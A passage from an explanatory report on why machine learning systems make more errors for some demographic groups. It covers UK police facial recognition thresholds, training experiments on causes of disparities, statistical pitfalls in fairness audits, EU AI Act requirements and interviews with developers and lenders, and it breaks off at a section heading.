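The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, would not tell Liberty Investigates which threshold the police use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test reports that over 99% of searches returned the right person "at the operational setting used by police". In the test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, so the false positive rates at the setting police used are probably close to those at 0.80, or higher. The *Summary* also acknowledges that some groups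 were more likely to appear wrongly in the results at the police setting, "in a limited set of circumstances".

These rates can't be applied directly to the real database. It holds about 100 times as many photographs as the test did, which gives more chances of a false match. On the other hand, Black women made up about a sixth of the custody photographs in the test but only about 1% of the arrests in the police figures that the laboratory cites.

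A false positive can make a suspect of anyone whose custody photograph is in the database. The person falsely matched usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture, so the mix of people the police search for also affects who is at risk. The laboratory estimated this effect at a threshold of 0.70, assuming that the mix matched the arrest figures and still assuming a database with equal numbers from each group. White men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the top-ranked false matches, while Black women would be 1% of the people searched for and 9% of those false matches.

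### The reversal of 2024

Liberty Investigates obtained documents showing that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024 and raised the threshold in response. They reversed the change the following month, after the share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14% and forces complained.

The complaint is serious, because missing a suspect can leave a violent person free. But a possible match may be wrong. In the laboratory's test, the system returned the right person in 92% of searches for people in the database, even at the strictest threshold. With photographs as clear as those in the test, most of the lost matches would have been of the wrong people. CCTV stills are often much worse, so the forces may also have lost correct matches that scored too low. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show which happened, but the forces could have found out by investigating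 a sample of the matches that the higher threshold removed.

In 2025 HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, urged forces to "fully exploit" these searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. The inspectorate recommended that forces search the available databases before closing any investigation in which they had a suitable image.

The Home Office published the laboratory's findings in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had learned of the bias only the week before. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

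### Human review and a new algorithm

The Home Office's main defence was that the software doesn't decide anything. It said that a trained operator compares the returned faces with the picture by eye, and an investigating officer checks any match again. The police must also look for other evidence before acting. The laboratory did not test how well these checks work, so its figures cover the software's errors, not those that remain after review. There is reason for caution because doctors at the American hospital also had the final say and changed little.

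The Home Office also bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a separate test by the laboratory describes settings at which this algorithm is highly accurate and shows no significant difference between groups. But it adds that the police can consider changing the settings later "as a matter of operational policy". If forces again complained of too few matches, lowering the threshold might bring back a disparity.

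Police forces can already lower the threshold without a judge's approval when they use live facial recognition, which scans passers-by with different software. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Home Office adopted the laboratory's recommended threshold of 0.64, but some police systems use 0.6.

### When the error stopped being unanticipated

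People learned of the disparity in the Police National Database at different times. The police adopted the Cognitec software in 2021, after NIST had found unequal false positive rates in many face recognition algorithms in 2019. The error was therefore foreseeable, though perhaps nobody foresaw it. In Home Office tests in 2022, the new software returned seven times as many correct matches as the old one. According to Liberty Investigates, it also produced more false positives for women than for men, and its results differed between ethnic groups.

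After those tests, the Home Office knew about the disparity, even if it did not yet know its exact size. In October 2024 the police chiefs withdrew their own remedy, and from then on the police kept using the system despite the known error. The people in the database could not object because they did not find out for another year.

The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police, by contrast, paused live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. It is easier for one force to pause a system that scans crowds than to suspend a national database that every force relies on. Still, the Essex case shows that officials who discover a disparity can stop using the system while they investigate.

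### The inspection of 2026

In August 2026, the ICO urged police forces to improve how they manage data for facial recognition (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026). On 4 November, the government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

The same month, HMICFRS published an inspection that the Home Office had requested when it released the test results. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, summarises the findings. Police ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, compared with 14% under the higher threshold of 2024. The difference suggests that forces had not gone back to that threshold, though the two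 figures may not cover exactly the same searches.

The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Either the replacement had not yet taken over during the period they examined, or it had not solved the problem. They also found that in some cases officers relied too heavily on possible matches without making enough other checks. This undermines the Home Office's assurance about human review, although "some cases" does not show how often the checks failed.

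Forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches by November 2025, according to the police chiefs' documents. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the officials who oversee local forces, said that the lack of evidence of harm was "more by luck than design", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The inspection found that police did not always record their use of the software, which is another reason to doubt the figure. If an officer doesn't log a search, nobody can later tell that a false match led police to question the wrong person.

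## Theory and training experiments on the causes

Operational records can show that a system fails one group more often, but seldom why. To find the cause, researchers train the same kind of model several times, changing one thing about the data each time, and compare the error rates.

### How the average favours the larger group

Training usually minimises the average loss, where a loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, write this average as a sum over groups, each weighted by its share of the data. For two groups:

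average loss = (A's share × A's average loss) + (B's share × B's average loss)

Suppose group A supplies 95% of the data and group B 5%. Cutting A's loss by 0.1 lowers the overall average loss by 0.095, while the same cut for B lowers it by 0.005. A change that lowers A's loss by 0.1 and raises B's by 1 still lowers the overall average, by 0.045, so training favours it. This happens even if the data don't record who belongs to which group.

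There is a trade-off between the groups only if the model can't fit both well. In an extreme case adapted from Hashimoto and colleagues, a model must predict the same number for everyone. The right number is −1 for group A, which makes up 90% of the data, and 1 for group B. If the loss is the distance from the right number, predicting −1 gives the lowest average loss, 0.2, with a loss of 0 for A and 2 for B. Predicting 0 would give both groups the same loss, but the average would be 1. Squaring the distance gives large errors more weight, but the best prediction moves only to −0.8. A more flexible model that could tell the groups apart would predict the right number for each, so there would be no trade-off.

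### Bias, variance and noise

A group's small share of the training data is only one possible reason for a gap in error rates. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) divides each group's error into three parts.

Noise is the error that even the best possible rule would make with the recorded features. If two loan applicants have identical records and only one repays, any rule will get one of them wrong. The other two parts, bias and variance, both depend on the main prediction. If the model were trained many times, each time on a different sample of the same size, the main prediction for a case would be the answer that most of these models gave. Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error of the main prediction compared with the best possible rule. Variance measures how often individual models depart from the main prediction because of the sample they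 were trained on.

The gap between two groups is then the sum of three differences, ignoring its sign:

gap = | (noise in A − noise in B) + (bias in A − bias in B) + (variance in A − variance in B) |

For yes-or-no predictions, the parts of the error need weights, because a model that differs from a wrong main prediction is right. Each part has its own remedy. Two groups can also have the same error rate for different reasons, because differences between the groups in these parts can cancel out.

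| Part that differs | Typical cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple for the pattern in one group | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The group has too few examples | More data, especially from that group |
| Noise | The features predict the outcome poorly for one group | Better features |

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between groups, a model can have equal expected errors across them only if it gets more information or makes worse predictions than it could.

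Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on census records of 32,561 people, using models that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year without using sex as a feature. Their main model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Enlarging the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. They extrapolated this trend and estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data.

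Chen and colleagues looked for occupations with unusually large gaps to see what else might help. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other jobs, it missed 54.3% and 46.1%. The recorded features may explain pay better for male managers than for female managers, in which case finer job categories would help, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

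The same method suggested different remedies for two other datasets. One contained 13,244 book reviews, 18% of which covered books by women, and the task was to predict each reviewer's rating from the text. Predictions were worse for women's books, but the estimated noise was almost the same for both groups, and adding reviews of women's books removed the gap. In the other, a model used hospital notes to predict whether intensive care patients would die. Among cancer patients, its error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. More notes seemed unlikely to help, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

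### How far more data can close a gap

A learning curve shows how error falls as the training set grows. Suppose that each group's error follows the formula

error = floor + 3/√n

where n is the number of examples from that group and the floor is the error that remains with unlimited data. Group A has 90,000 examples and a floor of 5%. Since √90,000 is 300, its error is 5% + 1% = 6.0%. The table shows group B's error with two different floors.

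| Examples from B | B's error, floor 5% | Gap with A | B's error, floor 10% | Gap with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.5% | 8.5 points | 19.5% | 13.5 points |
| 10,000 | 8.0% | 2.0 points | 13.0% | 7.0 points |
| 90,000 | 6.0% | none | 11.0% | 5.0 points |

If both groups have the same error floor, more data closes the gap. If B's floor is 10% and A's is 5% because the features describe B's members poorly, a five-point gap remains however much data is added for both groups. A developer with only 1,000 examples from B would see a large gap in both cases and might not know which applied.

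Chen and colleagues found that curves of this general shape fitted their data well, but they warn that the floor is hard to estimate from small samples. The floor also combines noise with any bias that more data can't remove, so a high floor doesn't show whether to add features or change the model.

Speech recognition errors can fall slowly as training data grows. *TRIDENT* (2025), which proposes a system for emergency calls in Caribbean English, cites work by Madden and colleagues on Jamaican Patois. They collected about 43 hours of speech and fitted a formula in which the word error rate is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.269. Under that formula, doubling the data cuts the error rate by 17%, and halving the error rate takes about 13 times as much data. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts an error rate that approaches zero as data grows.

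The first hours of relevant data can still greatly reduce errors. OpenAI's Whisper Large got 89% of words wrong before training on this speech, while a smaller version of Whisper got 30% wrong after training on it.

### Spurious cues

Even a large data set with equal numbers from each group can teach a model a harmful shortcut. A spurious cue is something that goes along with the right answer in the training data but doesn't cause it. Suppose a developer trains a model to detect depression from these 1,000 invented voice recordings:

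| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 400 | 100 |
| Men | 100 | 400 |

Half of the speakers are women and half are depressed, but 80% of the women are depressed, compared with 20% of the men. A model that labels every woman depressed and every man healthy will therefore be right 80% of the time, but it will miss every depressed man and wrongly flag every healthy woman. With 250 recordings for each combination of gender and diagnosis, the same shortcut would be right only half the time.

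*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of research on bias in speech systems, describes an experiment in which Bailey and Plumbley balanced women and men within each diagnosis in the training data. This removed the link between gender and depression that the models had exploited. The survey cites a later study in which balancing the data this way reduced the disparity between women and men.

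A related distortion arises when the training data contain the wrong proportion of outcomes for one group. *Provable Detection of Propagating Sampling Bias in Prediction Models* (Ravishankar, Mo and colleagues, 2023) works out how far this distortion carries over into predictions. Suppose 40% of the people in a group reoffend, odds of 2 to 3. If data collection doubles those odds to 4 to 3, a model with plenty of data will learn a rate of 57%, and more data collected in the same way won't correct it.

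The researchers tested the theory on public records of American defendants. They resampled the training data so that reoffenders from a chosen subgroup appeared too often, retrained the models, and compared their predictions with the outcomes in unaltered data. As they increased the distortion, the bias in the predictions grew about as the theory predicted. Having more or fewer records of a subgroup does not cause this distortion if the proportion of reoffenders among them is right.

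### Labels that are wrong more often for one group

Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, deliberately put errors into the labels of one group at a time. They used about 192,000 breast X-rays, which a model had to classify as dense or not dense. They grouped the images by the maker of the X-ray machine: Hologic (89% of the images), GE (8%) and Fujifilm (3%). In the chosen group, they took 30% of the patients in the less extreme of the two dense categories and relabelled their images "not dense". They then tested the model against the original labels. The table shows the share of dense images it detected.

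| Images with wrong labels | Fujifilm | GE | Hologic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 91.4% | 91.5% |
| Fujifilm training images | 75.0% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Hologic training images | 93.8% | 94.3% | 89.8% |
| Hologic training and validation images | 84.4% | 82.8% | 51.8% |

Wrong labels in the smallest group did almost no harm to other groups. The researchers suggest that the model learned to associate the wrong labels with that group's images. This was possible because the machines leave recognisable traces in the images, from which a separate classifier identified the maker almost perfectly. When the researchers assigned images to groups at random, nothing in an image indicated its group, and any damage from wrong labels spread evenly across the groups.

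The last row differs from the third only in the validation data, which the researchers used to set the model's threshold for a false positive rate of 10%. When the validation labels were wrong too, correctly detected dense images counted as false positives. This raised the threshold, and the model missed almost half of the dense images from Hologic machines. A developer with only the faulty labels would see no sign of the problem.

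Findings about X-ray machines may not apply to demographic groups, because the effect of wrong labels on patients of one sex or ethnicity may depend on how easily a model can recognise them. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) measured how well models recognised such characteristics in eleven combinations of a medical data set and a characteristic. The AUC scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deleting the group's name from the records therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will treat everyone's images alike. More data wouldn't help either if the new labels had the same fault, as with the hospital software that used cost as a measure of illness.

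### When badly served users leave

The data can also become less representative because of the model's own errors. Many companies retrain their systems on data from current users. If a system serves one group badly, more of that group's members may give up on it, and the next version will learn from fewer of them. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the number of users in each group with a simple equation:

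users next round = (current users × share who stay) + new users

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round, and the share who leave equals the group's error rate. A group with 10% errors settles at 10,000 users, where 1,000 leave and 1,000 join each round. A group with 20% errors settles at 5,000. The second group supplies half of the newcomers but only a third of the data for retraining, which may raise its error rate further.

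Hashimoto and colleagues showed in a simulation that the loop can start even when two groups are equally large and the first model is about equally accurate for both. Chance differences left one group slightly smaller, and the next model favoured the larger one. In most runs, the model's accuracy for the shrinking group fell quickly after about 300 rounds.

The researchers also tested a remedy called distributionally robust optimisation, which gives more weight to the examples that a model handles worst. It ignores losses below a cut-off and squares the amount by which other losses exceed it. With a cut-off of 1, losses of 0.5, 2 and 4 count as 0, 1 and 9. The method doesn't require data on who belongs to which group. In the simulation, it kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 80%.

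To test the robust method with people, the researchers trained autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets. They varied the share of tweets in African American Language (AAL) from 10% to 90% and, for each mix, trained one system in the ordinary way and one with the robust method. Each of 1,000 online workers used one of the systems to copy ten tweets, then rated it and said whether they would use it again. The researchers put these answers into their equation to simulate changes over time. Compared with ordinary training, robust training raised the median satisfaction of people copying AAL tweets from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would use the system again from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard English.

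This is evidence that the mix of data affects whether people want to keep using a system, but nobody in the experiment stopped using one. The workers were also copying tweets they had been given, so they may have reacted differently from people writing in their own dialect.

A serious weakness of robust training is that it may give extra weight to labelling mistakes when one group's labels are often wrong, because mislabelled examples also tend to have high losses. Hashimoto and colleagues also consider it unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, partly because the badly served cases it finds may not match the groups that have historically faced discrimination.

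*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) extends the model of departing users to people who leave because they dislike a decision. A bank's rejected applicants may not return even if the rejections were accurate. Equal accuracy across groups would then not be enough to keep the data representative.

### Is balanced data enough?

A common proposal is to train on equal numbers of examples from each group. In the learning-curve example with equal floors, a developer could discard 89,000 of A's examples so that both groups have 1,000. Both would then have an error rate of 14.5%, but the gap would disappear only because A's error had more than doubled. Alternatively, the developer could count each of B's examples 90 times, which would give the groups equal weight in the average loss. B would still have only 1,000 different examples, so this can't replace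 collecting more data from B.

Demographically balancing the training data does help in some experiments. *FairTalking-Bench* (2026) trained detectors of faked videos on two datasets, each with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake clips. One was demographically balanced. In the other, 65% of the people were male, 40% were white and 11% were Black. Detectors trained on the balanced set were more accurate and had smaller disparities. Extra data can't explain the difference, because the sets were the same size.

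*SynthFaces* (2026) reports a less complete success with a face recognition model trained on computer-generated faces of a balanced mix of people. Across five benchmarks, the highest error rate of any racial group was on average 1.10 times the lowest, compared with 1.53 times for a model trained on another synthetic collection. But the balanced model was less accurate overall. The two collections also came from different generators, so balance may not explain all of the reduction in the gap between groups.

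Training on the same number of examples from each group doesn't always make the error rates equal. When Chen and colleagues trained a model on as many reviews of books by women as of books by men, its predictions became clearly better for the books by women. The categories used to balance a data set may also be too crude. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) scored how strongly each face resembled several ethnic categories, and found that a data set with the same number of people in each category could still be unbalanced.

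Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, varied the mix of patients more systematically. They trained models to recognise skin cancer using seven sets of images, ranging from only men to only women, and tested them on equal numbers of both. Their basic model did better on men when men made up 75% or more of the training patients, but about equally well on both sexes when men made up 50%, 25% or even 5%. The model apparently needed fewer male patients to do well on men than female patients to do well on women.

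The researchers also tried three mixes of ages, and the models did best on the youngest patients with each one, even when only 5% of the training patients were 50 or under and 35% were over 80. Older patients' lesions may be harder to classify from an image, which would be a difference in noise. The set with mostly older patients was also half as large as the one with mostly younger patients, which could have affected the results. Raumanns and colleagues call their study exploratory and did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

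In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried to predict when the mix of groups in training data matters. They further trained models already trained on a random sample, using datasets of a fixed size and varying one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not the further training included any. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training excluded that source.

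Differences in how the model represented the groups internally predicted how much a group benefited from extra data. The researchers had first checked three more obvious explanations, none of which reliably predicted a larger benefit: that the group had been rare in the original training data, that the model had performed poorly on it, or that its cases were mostly of one outcome. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before it gives an answer. If healthy patients from two groups produce similar lists, and so do ill ones, the model learns much the same thing from examples of either group.

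Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on the effect. Suppose that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the two groups' lists differ by at most ε on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct). If only the final step of the model is retrained, changing the mix can alter a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus any change in overall accuracy. When ε is 0.01, that is two percentage points plus the overall change. The guarantee is of little use for larger differences, since an ε of 0.17 allows a change of 34 points plus the overall change.

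They then applied the idea to two large models for radiology. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle or type of X-ray raised average accuracy across the groups by about three points. A hospital that equalised the numbers of women and men might therefore be balancing the wrong characteristic. The models had already been trained on many kinds of patient, which probably made the effects smaller. When the researchers trained their smaller models from scratch, the mix of training data mattered more, but the same pattern held. They warn against using such results as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups.

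The order in which a model receives its data can also matter. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, July 2026) reports experiments on detecting COVID-19 in chest scans. The researchers used an image generator to produce 40,000 artificial scans, with equal numbers for each combination of sex, age band and diagnosis. The table gives results on real scans, using a score (the Matthews correlation coefficient) that is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guesses. The groups are ten combinations of sex and age.

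| Training data | Average across groups | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.784 | 0.172 |
| A rebalanced subset of the real images | 0.728 | 0.204 |
| 40,000 artificial and 500 real images, mixed together | 0.696 | 0.157 |
| The same 40,000 artificial images, then 585 real ones | 0.805 | 0.524 |

The last two models learned from almost the same data, yet the worst-served group's score was more than three times as high when the real images were kept for a second stage of training. Rebalancing the real images alone raised that score only from 0.172 to 0.204. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that in the mixed set, where artificial images outnumbered real ones 80 to 1, the real ones had too little influence to correct the generator's mistakes. In the second stage of the two-stage method, the model learned only from real images and in smaller steps.

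The order of training and the mix of data both affected the average score. Changing the order changed the average by 0.11. The average was also about 0.12 lower when the artificial images in the first stage copied the imbalance of the real data than when they were balanced. Order clearly mattered more only for the worst-served group, so the paper's conclusion that the improvement came from the order of training and not from the data is too strong.

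The experiment used one collection of scans and one generator. The generator had been trained on 62,829 other real images, so the successful method needed far more real data than the 585 images in its second stage. The researchers also appear to have tested the models on the images used to train the generator, which could inflate the results of any model trained on its output. This matters less for the comparison between the two orders, since both used the same artificial images.

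## Why the errors go unnoticed: statistics, interviews and surveys

Developers can miss a large disparity when one group is small, even if they report results separately for each group. An overall error rate can also hide the disparity. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 cases in a test set (2%) come from group B. If the model errs on 10% of B's cases and 5% of everyone else's, its overall error rate is 5.1%.

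Calculating B's rate separately brings out the 10%, but 100 cases can't establish it precisely. A common approximation for the 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(error rate × (1 − error rate) ÷ number of cases)

For 10 errors in 100 cases, the margin of error is 5.9 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 4% to 16% and includes the 5% error rate for everyone else. The developer may also see fewer than 10 errors by chance. If B's true error rate is 10%, 100 cases have about a one-in-five chance of containing seven errors or fewer. Seven errors would not look alarming, because a group with a true rate of 5% would produce seven or more almost a quarter of the time.

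Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. The developer can do this by adding 300 cases from B, without enlarging the whole test set to 20,000. With 40 errors in 400 cases, the interval would run from 7% to 13%.

### False alarms from many comparisons

Checking more groups creates the opposite problem of false alarms. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than 5% of the time (a p-value below 0.05). If a tester makes 44 independent comparisons on a model with no real disparities, about two will still appear significant on average, and the chance of at least one false alarm is about 90%.

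*Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) audits four models that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. Learning software uses such predictions to choose what a student should practise. In each of 44 comparisons, the researchers measured the gap in a model's performance between two groups, then shuffled the students' group labels 200 times to see how often chance produced a gap as large. In data from the Open University, a British distance-learning university, all four models showed a gap between students over 35 and younger ones, with p-values of 0.035 or less.

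None of these age gaps remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The researchers used the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which ranks all the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 × its rank ÷ 44, so the limit for the tenth-smallest is about 0.011. The method counts as significant every result up to the last one whose p-value is within its limit.

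The age gaps were not statistically significant after the correction, but this doesn't prove that the models serve older students equally well. On the study's scale, the age gaps were 0.014 to 0.017, almost as large as the gender gaps of 0.015 to 0.019, which remained significant for three of the four models. A modest but real gap can easily miss significance when each student contributes only seven or eight predictions. The agreement between the four models adds little evidence, because the researchers tested them all on the same students. In a much larger set of school mathematics answers, one model's age gaps remained significant after correction, and all four models did worse on pupils from poorer families.

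Picking out the worst-served group can also raise a false alarm. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of twelve groups and the tester has 161 people from each, the lowest-scoring group will, by chance, come out about five points too low on average. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found this problem in predictions from American census surveys. After an adjustment meant to equalise error rates, accuracy for the hardest-hit combination of race and sex typically fell 7.6 points more than overall accuracy. But the same comparison between two unadjusted models that differed only in their random seed and the records it selected gave 5.6 points.

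A tester can guard against this by collecting a fresh sample and checking only the group that looked worst in the first one. The second check matters more when a program searches through thousands of subgroups automatically.

### Missing and inferred group labels

A tester who doesn't know which group each person belongs to can't make any of these comparisons. Organisations often lack this information because they never asked for it, people declined to give it, or their records are inconsistent, as Tomar notes. American lenders also have a legal reason not to ask. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) says the law explicitly requires lenders to test for discrimination when they collect demographic data. Outside auditors may have even less information, since they often receive only a bank's loan predictions, according to *Beyond Internal Data* (2025).

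Many lenders therefore guess people's ethnicity. Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues describe the usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, in *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024). It combines census figures on the ethnicity of people who share the person's surname with the ethnic makeup of the person's neighbourhood. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white, which gives odds of 1 to 1. If Black Americans are four times as likely as white Americans to live in this person's neighbourhood, the odds become 4 to 1, and the method gives an 80% probability that the person is Black.

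The guesses are much better for some groups than for others. In 2009 figures, their AUC was 0.93 to 0.95 for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans, but 0.77 for people of more than one race and only 0.61 for Native Americans, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Auditors who rely on these guesses can therefore learn little about Native Americans.

To estimate a group's error rate, an auditor can count each person in proportion to the probabilities, so that someone with an 80% probability of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black person and 0.2 of a white one. This can hide a disparity even if the probabilities are exactly right. Suppose a model errs on 20% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, and the auditor knows only which of two neighbourhoods each applicant lives in:

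| | Black applicants | White applicants | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood X | 800 | 200 | 160 + 20 = 180 |
| Neighbourhood Y | 200 | 800 | 40 + 80 = 120 |

The auditor's estimates are

- for Black applicants, (0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 120) ÷ 1,000 = 16.8%
- for white applicants, (0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 120) ÷ 1,000 = 13.2%

The method estimates the gap at 3.6 points instead of the true 10, because it attributes some of the errors on Black applicants to their white neighbours. If the error rate depended only on where people live, the estimates would have been correct. In other circumstances, guessing can exaggerate a gap.

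Wastvedt and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation under a range of assumptions about how wrong the guesses of race are. They tried this on 100,000 records with a model like those doctors use to choose which women to test for osteoporosis. When they assumed that mistakes in guessing race were unrelated to the model's mistakes, some differences in false positive rates remained even with poor guesses. In the worst case they considered, the ranges of possible false positive rates for all four groups overlapped. They had to leave out Asian Americans and people of more than one race because they had no accurate figures on how common osteoporosis is in those groups.

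Incomplete records can still be useful. Tomar hid some or all of the race and sex labels from several methods for reducing disparities, and the audit then recommended a different method in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a new random seed changed the recommendation more often, in 54%. But Tomar always measured the disparities with complete labels, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor could measure them from partial records.

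### What EU law requires and permits

Article 10 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring. Developers must examine their training and test data for biases that are likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and must take measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. They must also look for gaps in the data, which must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose.

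These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

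Looking for bias may require data on ethnicity, religion or health, which EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process. The original Act made an exception for developers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a, *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*, which already applies. A developer may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must also keep the data secure, record why they were necessary, give no other party access to them, and delete them once the bias has been corrected. The ban on access could make it hard to bring in an outside auditor, and a developer who deletes the data may have to collect them again to test the next version.

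The amendment also extended the exception to organisations that use high-risk systems and to the developers and users of other AI systems. The article "does not create any obligation" for them to look for bias. Even with the exception, a company that has never asked its customers about their ethnicity must ask or guess. Sex and age are not among the sensitive categories, so these special conditions don't restrict tests for differences between women and men or between age groups.

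### What developers test

Interviews with developers suggest that disparities also escape notice simply because nobody ran the right test. *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (Holstein et al., 2019), the best-known early study, drew on interviews with 35 people who worked on machine learning products and a survey of 267. Some teams had learned of serious problems only from customers' complaints or press coverage. Interviewees also worried about groups or errors that nobody on the team had thought to check.

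More recent interviews describe similar difficulties. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people in mid-2024 at a South American software company with 1,200 employees. The interviewees worked on four projects, including a face recognition system and a program that translates sign language into Portuguese text. They mostly improvised their fairness testing, and they were short of time, suitable tools and diverse data. The researchers began by interviewing software testers but found that data scientists, programmers and designers each did some of the checking. The evidence is limited to one company and to interviews of 15 to 25 minutes.

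*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025) interviewed volunteers recruited through LinkedIn and personal contacts, and acknowledges that they may be more interested in fairness than other developers. If so, ordinary practice is probably less thorough than such interviews suggest.

American lenders are a useful contrast because the law has forbidden them to discriminate for about 50 years, and regulators send examiners to check. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers from dozens of organisations. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending, and these lenders almost always tested their models.

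Even these tests can miss errors. One engineer told the researchers that lenders mostly test credit models for differences by race and sex because regulators seem satisfied with that, although the law also covers age and other characteristics. Many tests compare outcomes such as approval rates, which can be equal across groups even when error rates are not. One institution counted a model as low-risk if the gap between groups in predicted default rates was no larger than the gap in their past rates. If the past records were distorted, the model could reproduce the distortion and still pass. The hospital software could have passed a test of its cost predictions in the same way.

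### Findings that never reach the engineers

At many of the lenders, only a separate compliance team may see data on applicants' race. Lenders fear that letting engineers use such data to build a model, even to make it fairer, could count as illegal discrimination. Some engineers could not see the results of bias tests either. One said that after a bad result, the engineers "would just be told to change the model" without learning how. Another institution gives its engineers an automatic estimate of bias but limits how often they can run it, so they can't work out applicants' race by trial and error. Some companies have begun to let the engineers' own team do the testing.

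Users' complaints can also fail to reach engineers. William Damien's photo app gave him no way to report that a search for "dog" had returned his grandmother's portrait. A complaint that stops at a help desk does not appear in the engineers' records, and an interviewer who asks the engineers will not hear about it, so it is hard to estimate how many complaints are lost.

### Reasons not to look

Some organisations have reasons to avoid testing. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate could expose a company to legal risk. A company that finds a disparity and doesn't fix it has created evidence against itself. An outside supplier said that nobody tests for discrimination "out of the good and kindness of their heart", and that companies do it only because they fear regulation.

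Finding a disparity doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. At the lenders, business executives usually decide whether a fairer model is worth its cost. One interviewee described engineers who would not accept a fairer model that scored 0.49 instead of 0.5 on a common measure of performance. Yet the same companies may let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. Other lenders build thousands of models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1% or 2% of the best.

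Such interviews are good evidence that a practice exists and of the reasons people give for it. They can't show how common the practice is or that it caused a particular error to go unnoticed, and interviewees can't describe errors they haven't noticed. The lenders' staff said that regulators' examinations were the main reason for their tests. They are well placed to know, but comparing lenders with companies in other industries can't confirm it, because they differ in many ways besides regulation.

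Comparing lenders before and after a change in regulation would be a stronger test, and it may now be possible. Since the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, has removed liability for disparate impact (unjustified differences in outcomes, regardless of intent) from its main lending regulation. Courts have consistently found that the underlying law still forbids disparate impact. If lenders now test less, that would support the interviewees' explanation.

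### Company disclosures and 1,901 incidents

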